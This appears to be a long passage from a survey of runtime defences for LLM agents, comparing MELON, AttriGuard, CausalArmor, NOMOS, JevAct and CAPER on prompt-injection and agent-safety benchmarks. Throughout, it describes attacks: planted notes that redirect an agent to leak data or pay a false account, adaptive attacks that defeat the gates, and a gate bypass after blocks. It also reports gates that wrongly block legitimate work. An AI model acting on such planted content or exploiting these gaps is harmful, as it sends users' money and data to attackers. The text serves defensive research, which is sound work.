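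The ledger can also be out of date if someone else changes a record after the agent reads it. It would be safer to read a supplier's record again immediately before paying. If a record is missing, the gate requests it only when a condition explicitly requires that evidence; otherwise, the call can go ahead.

### How much checking a stored memory needs

Checking every remembered fact before every action would be slow, and the same fact can matter more for one action than another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably use it unchecked to send routine printed documents, but not to send a valuable item.

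Their argument can be put in terms of expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the memory is wrong, θ the loss from acting on a wrong memory, and κ the cost of declining to act. A check costs *c*. It confirms the memory with probability π, after which the chance of error falls to *p*⁺. If it contradicts the memory, the chance of error rises to *p*⁻. The expected costs are then:

- act immediately: *p*θ
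- decline: κ
- check first: *c* + π min(κ, *p*⁺θ) + (1 − π) min(κ, *p*⁻θ)

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of remembered account numbers are wrong, declining costs £20 in staff time, and a check costs £2 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. A confirmation would reduce the chance that a number is wrong to about 0.1%, and a contradiction would raise it to about 28%.

| Loss if the number is wrong | Pay immediately | Check first | Decline | Cheapest choice |
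|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £1.00 | £3.00 | £20.00 | Pay |
| £4,200 | £84.00 | £7.56 | £20.00 | Check |
| £20,000 | £400.00 | £22.00 | £20.00 | Decline |

Checking is worthwhile only when the result could change the decision. The agent should make a £50 payment regardless of what the check shows, so spending £2 on the check is a waste. A £20,000 payment is too risky even if the check confirms it, so the check again makes no difference.

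The 95% also depends on the check being independent of the memory. If the false number came from a planted note, a check that rereads the note would only confirm the number.

AMV-Guard, the gate built on this reasoning, works out which remembered facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, and chooses which checks are worth running. Wang and colleagues tested it in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, after making some of the agent's memories out of date. "Harmful actions" below are those the gate let through, as a share of all the cases it could judge.

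| Environment and method | Harmful actions | Safe actions allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, no checks | 66.7% | 100% | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 100% | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0.0% | 100% | 73.9% |
| AppWorld, no checks | 19.0% | 100% | 35.5% |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 54.7% | 11.0% |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 70.5% | 28.0% |

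On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard reduced harm to 0.0%, completed almost as many tasks as checking everything did, and spent 38% less on checks. Checking everything still let some harm through, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard can decline to act in those cases. The 0.0% excludes cases where the agent had misunderstood the task. When those are included, 7.0% of runs ended in harm.

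The AppWorld result is less encouraging and probably closer to what a new user should expect, because the researchers adjusted the gate to the new environment but didn't retrain it. The gate let 15.8% of unsafe actions through, and the agent's task completion rate was 7.5 percentage points lower than with no checks. The test used a simplified version of AMV-Guard on only 100 tasks, so these figures are imprecise.

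### Turning a written policy into a gate

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to write the rules once, before the agent starts work, instead of having people write them all by hand. The model goes through the policy five times, each time proposing rules that use only a fixed list of conditions. *NOMOS* keeps the rules that appear in most of the five attempts and then enforces them without a language model.

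Ordinary software also checks whether each proposed rule can work with the available tools. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. The software fixed the rule by exempting those two tools.

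Such defects affected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't work.

A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. NOMOS therefore replays old transcripts and counts the actions each rule would have blocked, much like log-only mode. In a telecoms trial, the policy required agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. In the replay, that rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

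In τ²-bench, NOMOS cut the share of database changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The 66.3% airline baseline falls to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes. With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

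*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a decision gate called JevAct, which uses a model to answer questions that code can't. A language model converts the policy into yes/no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code that works out facts from the records. A decision model then answers questions such as whether the customer asked for the change. It outputs only a probability for each possible answer. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

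JevAct sends a failed call back to the agent up to twice, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. This prevents endless loops, but it also means the gate can't stop an agent that persists with a bad call, such as a fraudulent payment.

On the airline tasks, the share solved in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for two. In a single trial with GPT-4.1, the ordinary agent solved 50.0% of tasks. Adding only the decision model's questions raised this to 57.1%, adding only the code raised it to 68.0%, and adding both raised it to 72.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the code reading the records. With gpt-oss-120b, asking the agent to reconsider every change improved consistency as much as the full gate did.

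In the telecoms tests, all eight models improved, helped by a separate check for agents that give up too early. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

The two systems tend to make different errors. JevAct's strict threshold leads it to block few good changes but miss many bad ones. In a test on 260 labelled airline changes, its decision model caught 32 of 101 bad changes and wrongly flagged two of 159 good ones. Forty-two of the bad changes passed every compiled question, because the questions check company policy and not exactly what the customer wanted, so a booking for the wrong day, for example, can pass them all.

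NOMOS is more likely to refuse when it lacks evidence, since many of its rules require a fact such as the customer's confirmation. Its misses on retail came largely from parts of the policy that it had never turned into rules. It can also block valid calls by applying a rule too broadly. One airline rule blocked every change to a basic-economy booking, although the policy allows a change of cabin on the same flights. Yu and colleagues had made the same mistake in the hand-written rules they used for comparison. The two sets of rules agreed on all 228 calls that NOMOS refused, so the comparison couldn't reveal the mistake.

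A fixed rule at least makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easier to find and correct. The published error rates don't show which system is more accurate overall, because one study measured violations in complete runs and the other used a set of labelled calls.

### Which record settles the payment

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a short policy they wrote themselves. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. Attack success fell from 46.5% to zero in 288 attacked runs. But in eight of those runs, the planted text still led the agent to pay someone in the user's payment history, which the rule allows. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. Like ROPE, the rule blocked a genuine payment whose account number appeared only in the bill.

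The bookkeeper could encounter both errors. Suppose the supplier's usual account is 20481632 and the attacker's is 77015598. The supplier later switches to 55120987, and another supplier uses 30667412. The table compares three possible rules. A provenance rule accepts only numbers sent from the supplier's verified email address. A history rule accepts any account the firm has paid before. A register rule accepts only the account listed for this supplier in a verified file.

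| Proposed payment to the supplier | Right account? | Provenance rule | History rule | Register rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20481632, from an invoice file | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| 77015598, from a stranger's note | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| 77015598, from the supplier's hijacked mailbox | No | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| 55120987, from the supplier's mailbox after a real change | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Allows, once staff have confirmed the change |
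| 30667412, from a stranger's note | No | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |

The message from the hijacked mailbox and the message about the real change of banks have the same provenance, so no provenance rule can tell them apart. A check against the register works because someone at the firm has confirmed the real new account through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

The register rule has to check the supplier and the account together. A list of approved accounts would let the last payment through, just as a list of the customer's cards would have let through the wrong refund in LedgerAgent's retail task. The gate also can't check the amount against the register, so it would need to compare the amount with something like the purchase order.

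These outcomes follow from how the rules work, and none of the benchmarks tested all three on the same payments. The gates on τ²-bench had an easier task than they would in a real firm, because they could rely on the benchmark's database. In a firm, a genuine payment to a new account would also have to wait until staff confirmed the change.

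## Experiments that run the agent a second time with altered input

The gates tested so far compare an action with something outside the model, such as a written policy or a supplier register. A counterfactual re-run doesn't need an outside reference. It runs the agent again with part of its input changed to find out what caused the action.

Researchers have tried two main ways of altering the input for the second run. One hides the user's request. If the agent still proposes the same action, the retrieved content probably caused it, because nothing else in the input calls for it. The other keeps the request but rewrites the retrieved content so that it no longer reads as an instruction. If the agent then stops proposing the action, the instruction probably caused it. In both versions, software compares only the proposed actions and does not carry them out, unlike in a trial execution.

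### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's request. Whenever the agent has read something and proposes its next tool calls, MELON takes four steps:

1. It replaces the request with a neutral prompt, which asks the model to summarise a file and follow any instructions in it.
2. It merges everything the agent's tools have returned so far into that one file and leaves out the agent's earlier actions.
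3. It runs the same model on this masked input and saves any tool calls the model proposes in a cache, which lasts for the rest of the task.
4. It compares each call from the original run with every call in the cache. An embedding model turns short descriptions of the calls into vectors, and MELON stops the agent if any pair has a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

The comparison covers only the recipients for emails, and the recipient and amount for payments. An attacker therefore can't avoid a match just because the model words the message differently each time.

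The neutral prompt is needed because a model that sees tool results without a request tends to invent plausible calls that continue the pattern. The cache handles differences in timing, since the original run may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the masked run goes straight to the attacker's. Zhu and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time in a test with GPT-4o. Attack success rose from 1.0% to 2.7% when they deleted the request instead of replacing it, to 1.8% without the cache, and to 17.3% when they compared the model's whole replies instead of only its tool calls. Any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 gave a success rate of about 1%.

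In version A, the masked run reads the invoice, the contract and the planted note, follows the note's instruction and proposes the email. If the original run proposes the payment first, MELON lets it through because it doesn't resemble the cached email. When the original run later proposes the email, MELON finds the match and stops the run.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four styles of attack. Each cell in the table below gives the rate without MELON, then the rate with it. The attack columns are averages over the four styles.

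| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attacker | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 69.1% → 58.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 57.7% → 50.5% | 46.5% → 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% | 54.7% → 46.3% |

The averages hide a large drop in completed user tasks under the strongest attack on GPT-4o. MELON cut that attack's success rate from 51.0% to 1.0%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 54.1% to 32.9%, because MELON ends the whole run when it finds a match. An attacker who couldn't steal the supplier list could still prevent the bookkeeper from paying anyone. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request after each tool result brought completion back up to 52.5%.

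MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can happen at the same time, so the total running time may not double.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON failed to detect. In 48 of them, the attacker needed no tool call, for example because the goal was to persuade the user to buy something expensive. In ten, the original run used information it already had, while the masked run looked it up again, so the calls didn't match. In the other eight, the agent made up information or called tools that didn't exist.

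### What "provable" means for MELON

The paper's full title calls MELON a "provable" defence. The proof covers an extended version that runs many masked prompts and averages their similarity scores. Let *n* be the number of prompts, θ the threshold for the average, and μ the expected score when there is an attack. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. If μ is above θ, it gives

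chance of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²)

A similar formula bounds the false-alarm rate when the expected score for a legitimate action is below θ. Zhu and colleagues give an example with *n* = 100, θ = 0.5, and expected scores of 0.7 for attacks and 0.3 for legitimate actions. The two formulas then bound each error rate at e⁻⁸, or about 0.034% (the paper prints 0.018%).

This guarantee is weak evidence about the tested defence, because the expected scores were assumed, not measured, and the tested version used only one masked prompt at a time. With *n* = 1 and the same scores, the formula guarantees only that MELON misses at most 92% of attacks. The stronger guarantee would require 100 extra model calls at every step.

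Averaging over more prompts doesn't help detect an attack whose expected score is below the threshold. If a version B attack had an expected score of 0.2, the chance of detecting it by averaging 100 prompts would be at most e⁻¹⁸. The proof therefore assumes that attacks and legitimate actions score differently, which is what a user would most want to know.

### AttriGuard

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and alters the retrieved content. It builds a shadow input from the request, an exact copy of the agent's earlier actions, and a rewritten version of everything the agent has retrieved. It copies the earlier actions because two independent runs of the same agent can diverge for harmless reasons.

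A separate model does the rewriting, turning code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into descriptions. For example, it would replace an order to send a report with a statement that the text contains an instruction to send one. A stricter setting also removes reasons that make an action appear necessary. Names, numbers and dates are supposed to stay the same.

AttriGuard then runs the agent's model on the shadow input and compares each original call with the shadow calls:

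- If no shadow call uses the same tool, it blocks the original call.
- If a shadow call has the same tool and the same arguments, it allows the call.
- If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, it asks a language model to judge the difference.

The judge receives only the user's request, the original call and the shadow calls that use the same tool. It is told to allow a call that means much the same as a shadow call, or that is clearly another logical step towards the user's request. It may also accept a differently worded summary, or a call that handles only some of the items on the same list. It should block a harmful operation that neither the shadow run nor the request supports, and a call whose suspicious target, such as a different web address, conflicts with the shadow run's.

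In version A, the shadow input still includes the request to pay the invoice, but the note only describes an email that someone wants sent. The shadow run should propose the payment but not the email. AttriGuard would then block the email and let the payment through. After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, then continues with the task.

A simpler design would have the agent work only from the rewritten content. He et al. tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, and the agent completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% under AttriGuard, probably because rewriting loses details that the agent needs. Rewriting only the code-like structures was too weak, since 12.2% of attacks succeeded, but none succeeded when commands were rewritten too.

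### Why version B can pass both tests

The planted note in version B gives a false account number but no instruction. In the masked run, MELON tells the agent to summarise the file and follow any instructions. The agent finds none, so it proposes no payment and the cache stays empty. The payment in the original run then matches nothing in the cache and goes through. MELON's premise is that a successful attack makes the agent's action independent of the user's request, but this payment still depends on it.

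AttriGuard's shadow run still contains the request and the false number, because the rewriting preserves facts. If the shadow run proposes the same payment to that number, the two calls match exactly and AttriGuard allows the payment without calling the judge. If the rewriting makes the claim sound less certain, the shadow run might choose the number in the contract instead. The judge would then receive two different recipients and could block the payment, but this depends on how the model weighs the two documents.

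This agrees with the earlier tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, in which MELON did not do significantly better than no defence against attacks that altered a call's arguments. The method of He and colleagues has a related limit, which they acknowledge. The more a user lets outside content determine an important argument, the less that content has to act like an instruction, and a causal test can't show whether the content is authentic.

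### Results for AttriGuard, and a retest of MELON

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models, and attack success fell to zero or close to it in every setting. They published full comparisons with MELON for two of the models. The times below include all the defence's model calls and come from runs under one of the stronger attacks.

| Model and defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attacker | Tasks completed under attack | Average time |
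|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 16.9% | 57.6% | 42.7% | 11.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON | 0.3% | 54.4% | 34.7% | 16.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 0.0% | 67.4% | 52.3% | 32.4 s |
| Llama-3.3-70B, none | 15.5% | 59.8% | 47.7% | 14.2 s |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MELON | 10.5% | 54.4% | 45.5% | 29.5 s |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AttriGuard | 0.0% | 54.4% | 48.0% | 41.2 s |

MELON let through 10.5% of attacks on Llama-3.3-70B here but only 1.3% in its designers' own tests. The two groups used different attacks and somewhat different tasks, so both figures could be right, but MELON's results depend on the setup. Gemini also completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it, which is odd because a gate can't make an agent more capable. AttriGuard's added instruction to make all independent tool calls in the same step may have helped, or the increase may be due to chance.

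AttriGuard makes extra model calls, including a shadow run for each step that proposes a tool call, calls to rewrite newly retrieved content, and sometimes a call to the judge. On Llama, the agent's own input roughly doubled, from about 22,800 to 45,400 tokens per task. These token counts exclude the text processed by the separate model that rewrites and judges, but the times include that model's work.

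Before testing, He and colleagues removed four user tasks and 62 attacked cases from AgentDojo. These were attacks that needed no tool call, and cases where the user had let attacker-editable content fully determine the harmful action. They disclosed these exclusions, but the zeros don't cover the situation in which a bookkeeper most depends on documents.

Testing with fixed attacks also makes defences look stronger than they are. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to eight earlier defences, and more than 50% of the attacks succeeded against each one. In a 2026 retest with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 82.0% of the time against MELON and 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, but the retest used only 61 cases and was run by AttriGuard's designers, He and colleagues.

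### Measuring influence one source at a time

Running the agent twice at every step is expensive. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, check only actions with serious consequences, such as sending a message or writing a file. Their defence measures how much each part of the input contributed to the proposed action. For an action *Y*, a full input *C* and one source *X*, such as the user's request or a single tool result, the score is

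Δ(*X*) = [log P(*Y* given *C*) − log P(*Y* given *C* without *X*)] / (length of *Y*)

Suppose the model would send the email in version A with probability 0.6 given the full input, 0.5 without the bookkeeper's request, and 0.001 without the planted note. Before dividing by length, the request scores about 0.2 and the note about 6.4. CausalArmor flags any source that scores higher than the request. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged text, and the software hides the agent's earlier reasoning in case the note has already influenced it. The agent uses this cleaned input to propose its next action. A smaller model calculates all the scores in one batch, which keeps the delay low.

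Attack success on AgentDojo was near zero. In a harder retail test with Gemini 3 Pro, attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 73.6% to 71.0%, but the time taken rose by 38%.

Kim and colleagues also give a conditional guarantee that, over *T* steps with *k* possible harmful actions, the chance of any of them running is at most *T* × *k* × exp(−(β + γ)). β is how strongly the model favours the user's action when no untrusted text is present, and γ is how strongly the cleaned text favours the user's action over a harmful one, both measured in log-probability. With ten steps and five harmful actions, the limit is 0.2% if β + γ is 10. If β + γ is 3, the formula gives 2.5, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability. The paper's measurements suggest that cleaning reduces the influence of planted text, but they don't include an estimate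 of γ for each harmful action. As with MELON, the proof depends on the defence already working fairly well.

Unlike the other two methods, CausalArmor would probably flag the note in version B, because the agent could hardly guess the account number without it. But the cleaning step removes instructions and keeps facts, so the false number would probably remain and the agent could propose the same payment again. An invoice with a genuine account number could also get a high score, because the agent could hardly guess that number either.

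### Influence without authority

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this last problem arises. In its example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and either types her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same payment either way, but in the second case the tool's result strongly influences it.

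They built 24 matched cases in which only the source of one value changed. No code for CausalArmor had been released, so they reconstructed its score from CausalArmor's paper. In all 24 cases, moving the value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the action look more like an attack. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user hadn't authorised. The score still responded to real attacks, but a threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm missed 62.5% or 75% of the unauthorised actions, depending on which model calculated the scores.

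AttriGuard also had trouble with these cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference isn't statistically clear, but there is no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often. Its judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones, but more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached the judge because they matched a shadow call exactly.

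AttriGuard did better in complete runs than on the 24 matched cases. On 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting outside text, it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions 13 times, and the agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of them. It also blocked authorised actions nine times, and the agent never recovered. The complete runs are probably the better guide to ordinary use because the matched cases were built to be difficult, though 14 tasks is a small sample.

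Ahad and colleagues also found a fault in the version they tested. After a block that left the agent with only empty results, the next group of tool calls could bypass the gate that normally checks them. This happened to 18 of 168 consequential calls, and two of those 18 had the unauthorised effect. This failure of complete mediation shows why the surrounding software needs testing as well as the causal method.

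### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

With no attacker present, MELON raised a false alarm on 9.3% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues report that in every case the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source without checking them. They argue that these alarms identify real risks and shouldn't count as errors.

That is reasonable for one of the paper's examples, a request to do everything on a to-do list from a web page, because the user may not know what the page contains. It is less convincing for another, a request to pay a bill stored in a file. Like most bills, it includes an instruction to transfer money to a given account. In MELON's masked run, the agent follows that instruction and proposes the payment. The legitimate payment in the original run matches it, so MELON stops the agent. Stopping such payments would interrupt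 much of a bookkeeper's ordinary work.

AttriGuard should usually make the opposite error. Its shadow run keeps the request to pay the bill, so the payment still makes sense after AttriGuard rewrites the bill's instruction as a description. The table shows the behaviour expected from each method's design. Only MELON's block on the genuine bill is a published result.

| What the agent proposes | MELON | AttriGuard |
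|---|---|---|
| Sending the supplier list, as a planted note instructs (version A) | Blocks | Blocks |
| Paying a false account number stated as a fact (version B) | Allows | Probably allows |
| Paying a genuine bill that asks for a transfer | Blocks | Probably allows |
| Paying the same bill after an attacker has changed the account number | Blocks | Probably allows |

Neither method treats the genuine bill and the altered one differently, because both bills influence the agent in the same way.

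He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls instead of blocking them. This would make MELON's false alarm on a bill much less disruptive, and a careful user could then check the account number against the supplier register. In version B, however, neither method is likely to flag the payment, so nobody would be asked to confirm it.

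## Experiments that execute the action in a copy before it counts

Unlike a counterfactual re-run, trial execution carries out the proposed action in an isolated copy. It is most useful when the action's effects are hard to predict from the tool call. For example, a command to run a project's clean-up script may delete three temporary files or the whole project, depending on what the script contains.

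### Imagining the result

Building a working copy of every tool is expensive, so some researchers have a language model make up the results. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) was an early example. When the agent under test proposes a tool call, another model writes a reply that the tool might have given. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to identify risks at scale. *Breaking Agents* (2024) used a similar emulator for more than 300 tools, partly because many real services require costly business subscriptions.

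A result predicted by a model can show whether an agent would attempt something dangerous, but it is weaker evidence for approving a particular action. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that ToolEmu's model predicts what a call will do, which may differ from what the code behind the call does. If an attacker has altered the clean-up script, a model that hasn't read it will probably predict an ordinary clean-up.

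*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) still uses this method. It gives a model the user's request, the proposed action and the environment, and asks it to simulate the execution and return a result.

### CAPER

Wu and colleagues built CAPER (Consequence-Aware Permission) to approve or block coding agents' shell commands, which are lines of text that tell a computer to run a program. Their main example is "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete old build files and then rebuild the software. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what "clean" deletes. In one workspace it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and version history.

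A gate that sees only the command must give the same answer in both workspaces. This is the problem of indistinguishable histories that Chen and colleagues describe. Running the command provides the missing information, and CAPER does this in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's files and programs and has no network access.
2. It runs the command in the container while a tracing program records which files the command opens or changes, which other programs it starts and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
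3. Software condenses this record into a short effects report.
4. An approver, which is a language model separate from the agent, reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

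The raw record is mostly routine activity and has a median size of 62.5 KB, compared with 0.9 KB for the report. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any files read that are likely to hold passwords or keys. For small text files, it also shows which lines changed. When a process produces output or attempts a connection, the report lists the files it had already read, since it may be sending their contents.

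In one test, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check which other software a project needed. The report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and tried to contact three outside addresses. No files changed, and the connections failed because the network was off. The approver blocked the command because the check did not require reading credentials or contacting those addresses.

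CAPER runs an approved command only once, so the agent continues with the files that the approver assessed. A system that tested a command in a copy and then repeated it on the original files might get a different result the second time.

The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without an effects report. The snapshot and tracing added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command, and a blocked command took about 1.5 seconds longer. At roughly ten commands per task, the approver, snapshot and tracing together add about 40 seconds. Model calls cost $0.019 per task, up from $0.006 without an approver. Most of the increase comes from the approver itself, which would have cost nearly as much without the report.

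### Harm on SABER

In SABER, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, an agent works on a software project inside a container. There are three kinds of task among its 716. In some, an attacker has planted instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. Others have no attacker, but the agent can choose a safe or a dangerous way to fulfil a reasonable request. In the rest, the request looks reasonable until the agent finds a warning in the files, for example that the database it was asked to reset is the live one.

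They tested 13 models with no gate. On the tasks with hidden instructions, harm occurred in 43.7% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.0% with GPT-5.4 and 84.3% with DeepSeek-R1. These rates exclude runs where the model failed the task without causing harm. Harm was about as common without an attacker, averaging 68.3% compared with 70.1% for hidden instructions, and it reached 82.5% on the tasks with warnings. A gate that detects only planted instructions would therefore miss much of the harm.

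Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on the 682 tasks that need only shell commands. The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the approver on GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column below covers the remaining runs, which caused no harm but neither completed the task nor stopped for a good reason.

| | Harm | Completed safely | Declined or paused before harm | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% | 13.8% |
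| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% | 25.6% |

CAPER prevented about two-thirds of the harm. Five approvers that judged only text, including the one built into Claude Code, left harm rates of 14.8% to 18.8%. But the agent completed fewer tasks with CAPER, and the share of runs in the last column nearly doubled. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, so these results don't show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

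The model made an even larger difference. Without an approver, harm occurred in 52.7% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. Hu and colleagues had reported 79.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but they scored harm differently. Wu and colleagues corrected several scoring rules that had counted harmless commands, such as a search for a dangerous word, as harmful. Under the original rules, the harm rate was 9.0% with CAPER and 22.9% without an approver.

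Of the 682 tasks, 275 contain planted instructions, but Wu and colleagues don't report a separate result for them, so the overall harm rate of 6.7% doesn't show how well CAPER resists indirect prompt injection. Their percentages for each type of harm imply that they scored 580 tasks, of which 39 ended in harm with CAPER and 114 without approval. If all 39 contained planted instructions, the harm rate on tasks with such instructions would be at least 14%.

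CAPER helped most against information leaks, which fell from 27.2% to 4.3%, and code tampering, which fell from 16.7% to 2.6%. Data destruction fell less, from 27.3% to 14.3%, and file system damage fell only from 14.9% to 10.6%. Perhaps deletions are harder to judge because many legitimate tasks require them, whereas few require a program to read a password file and then contact an unknown party.

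### Dangerous tools and their safe twins

Wu and colleagues' other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, measures false blocks as well as harm. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to do a routine job, such as deploying a project, by running a particular tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user didn't mention. The harmful code may be in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program that is hard to read. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command, but with a tool that does only the job.

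These tasks are more like version B of the invoice attack than version A. The agent runs the command the user asked for, and the harm comes from something the user can't see.

Without an approver, the harmful change went through in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks. With CAPER, this fell to 7.8%, or eight tasks. The approver blocked the tool in only one safe twin, a false-block rate of 1.0%. The share of dangerous tasks completed safely rose from 17.6% to 60.8%. Agents could still finish these tasks because they learned why the approver had blocked a command and could look for another way. In one task, a compiled deployment tool replaced a source file with the comment "removed". CAPER blocked it, and the agent deployed the project by copying the files itself.

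In another task, a database update also deleted three tables. The report couldn't show the tables, but it showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the approver blocked the command. The decision was right, but the drop in size was a crude clue, because a legitimate update that removes an obsolete table would also shrink the database.

The 1.0% false-block rate counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, so it blocked some command in at least five of the 102 safe twins, even if the 107 include every dangerous task. With only 102 twins, the true false-block rate under this definition could be as high as about 5%.

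### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues also varied what the approver could see. In the predicted-effects version, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then described what would probably happen. The harm and completion rates below are for dangerous tasks, and the false-block rates are for safe twins.

| What the approver sees | Harm | Completed safely | False blocks |
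|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, but not the changed lines | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |

Prediction and observation prevented similar amounts of harm. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks and could easily be chance, but the difference in false blocks is far too large for that.

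Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and 10 of them are dangerous. At these rates, the approver given predicted effects would allow about 0.4 harmful outcomes and wrongly interrupt about 612 safe tasks. Given observed effects, it would allow about 0.8 harmful outcomes and wrongly interrupt about 10 safe tasks. Prediction would be the better choice only if one harmful outcome were worse than wrongly interrupting about 1,500 safe tasks. Even then, people would probably switch off an approver that interrupted most of their work.

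Part of this difference arose because the predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that used one. But the approver also blocked 46.2% of the safe twins whose tool was a short readable script, when the model could see all the code. Wu and colleagues suggest that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. If so, better instructions or a better-calibrated approver might reduce false blocks without running anything. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a gate based on predicted consequences, similarly reports that less capable models without extra training often classify reasonable exploration as high risk.

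A less capable approver gained only part of the benefit from observed effects. Its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The accurate evidence did not make it better at recognising dangerous commands.

The changed lines matter mainly when a tool overwrites a file, since the report showed deletions with or without them. Harmful overwrites rose from three to ten when the changed lines were left out, because the report then showed only that a file's size had changed.

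More surprisingly, the approver did best when it was given only the command and the observed effects, with 1.0% harm and no false blocks. The full conversation may distract the approver or make the agent's plan seem more reasonable. This result probably wouldn't carry over to SABER, where whether a deletion is right depends on the request.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compared predicted with executed effects, in simulated workflows such as publishing a report or making a group booking. The table gives the results for an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B. Both scores are out of 100.

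| Gate | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Based on predicted effects | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Based on effects in an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Executing the action had no advantage here. The two studies are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured task completion instead of false blocks. Their tasks also test whether an agent stays within its permissions and keeps information private. Most of the effect of a call to publish a particular draft is clear from the call itself, so running it probably adds less information than running an unfamiliar script.

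They also show why a safety score should be reported with a measure of false blocks. When they reversed the predictions, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones looked safe, the safety score rose to 90.1 while task completion fell to 13.7.
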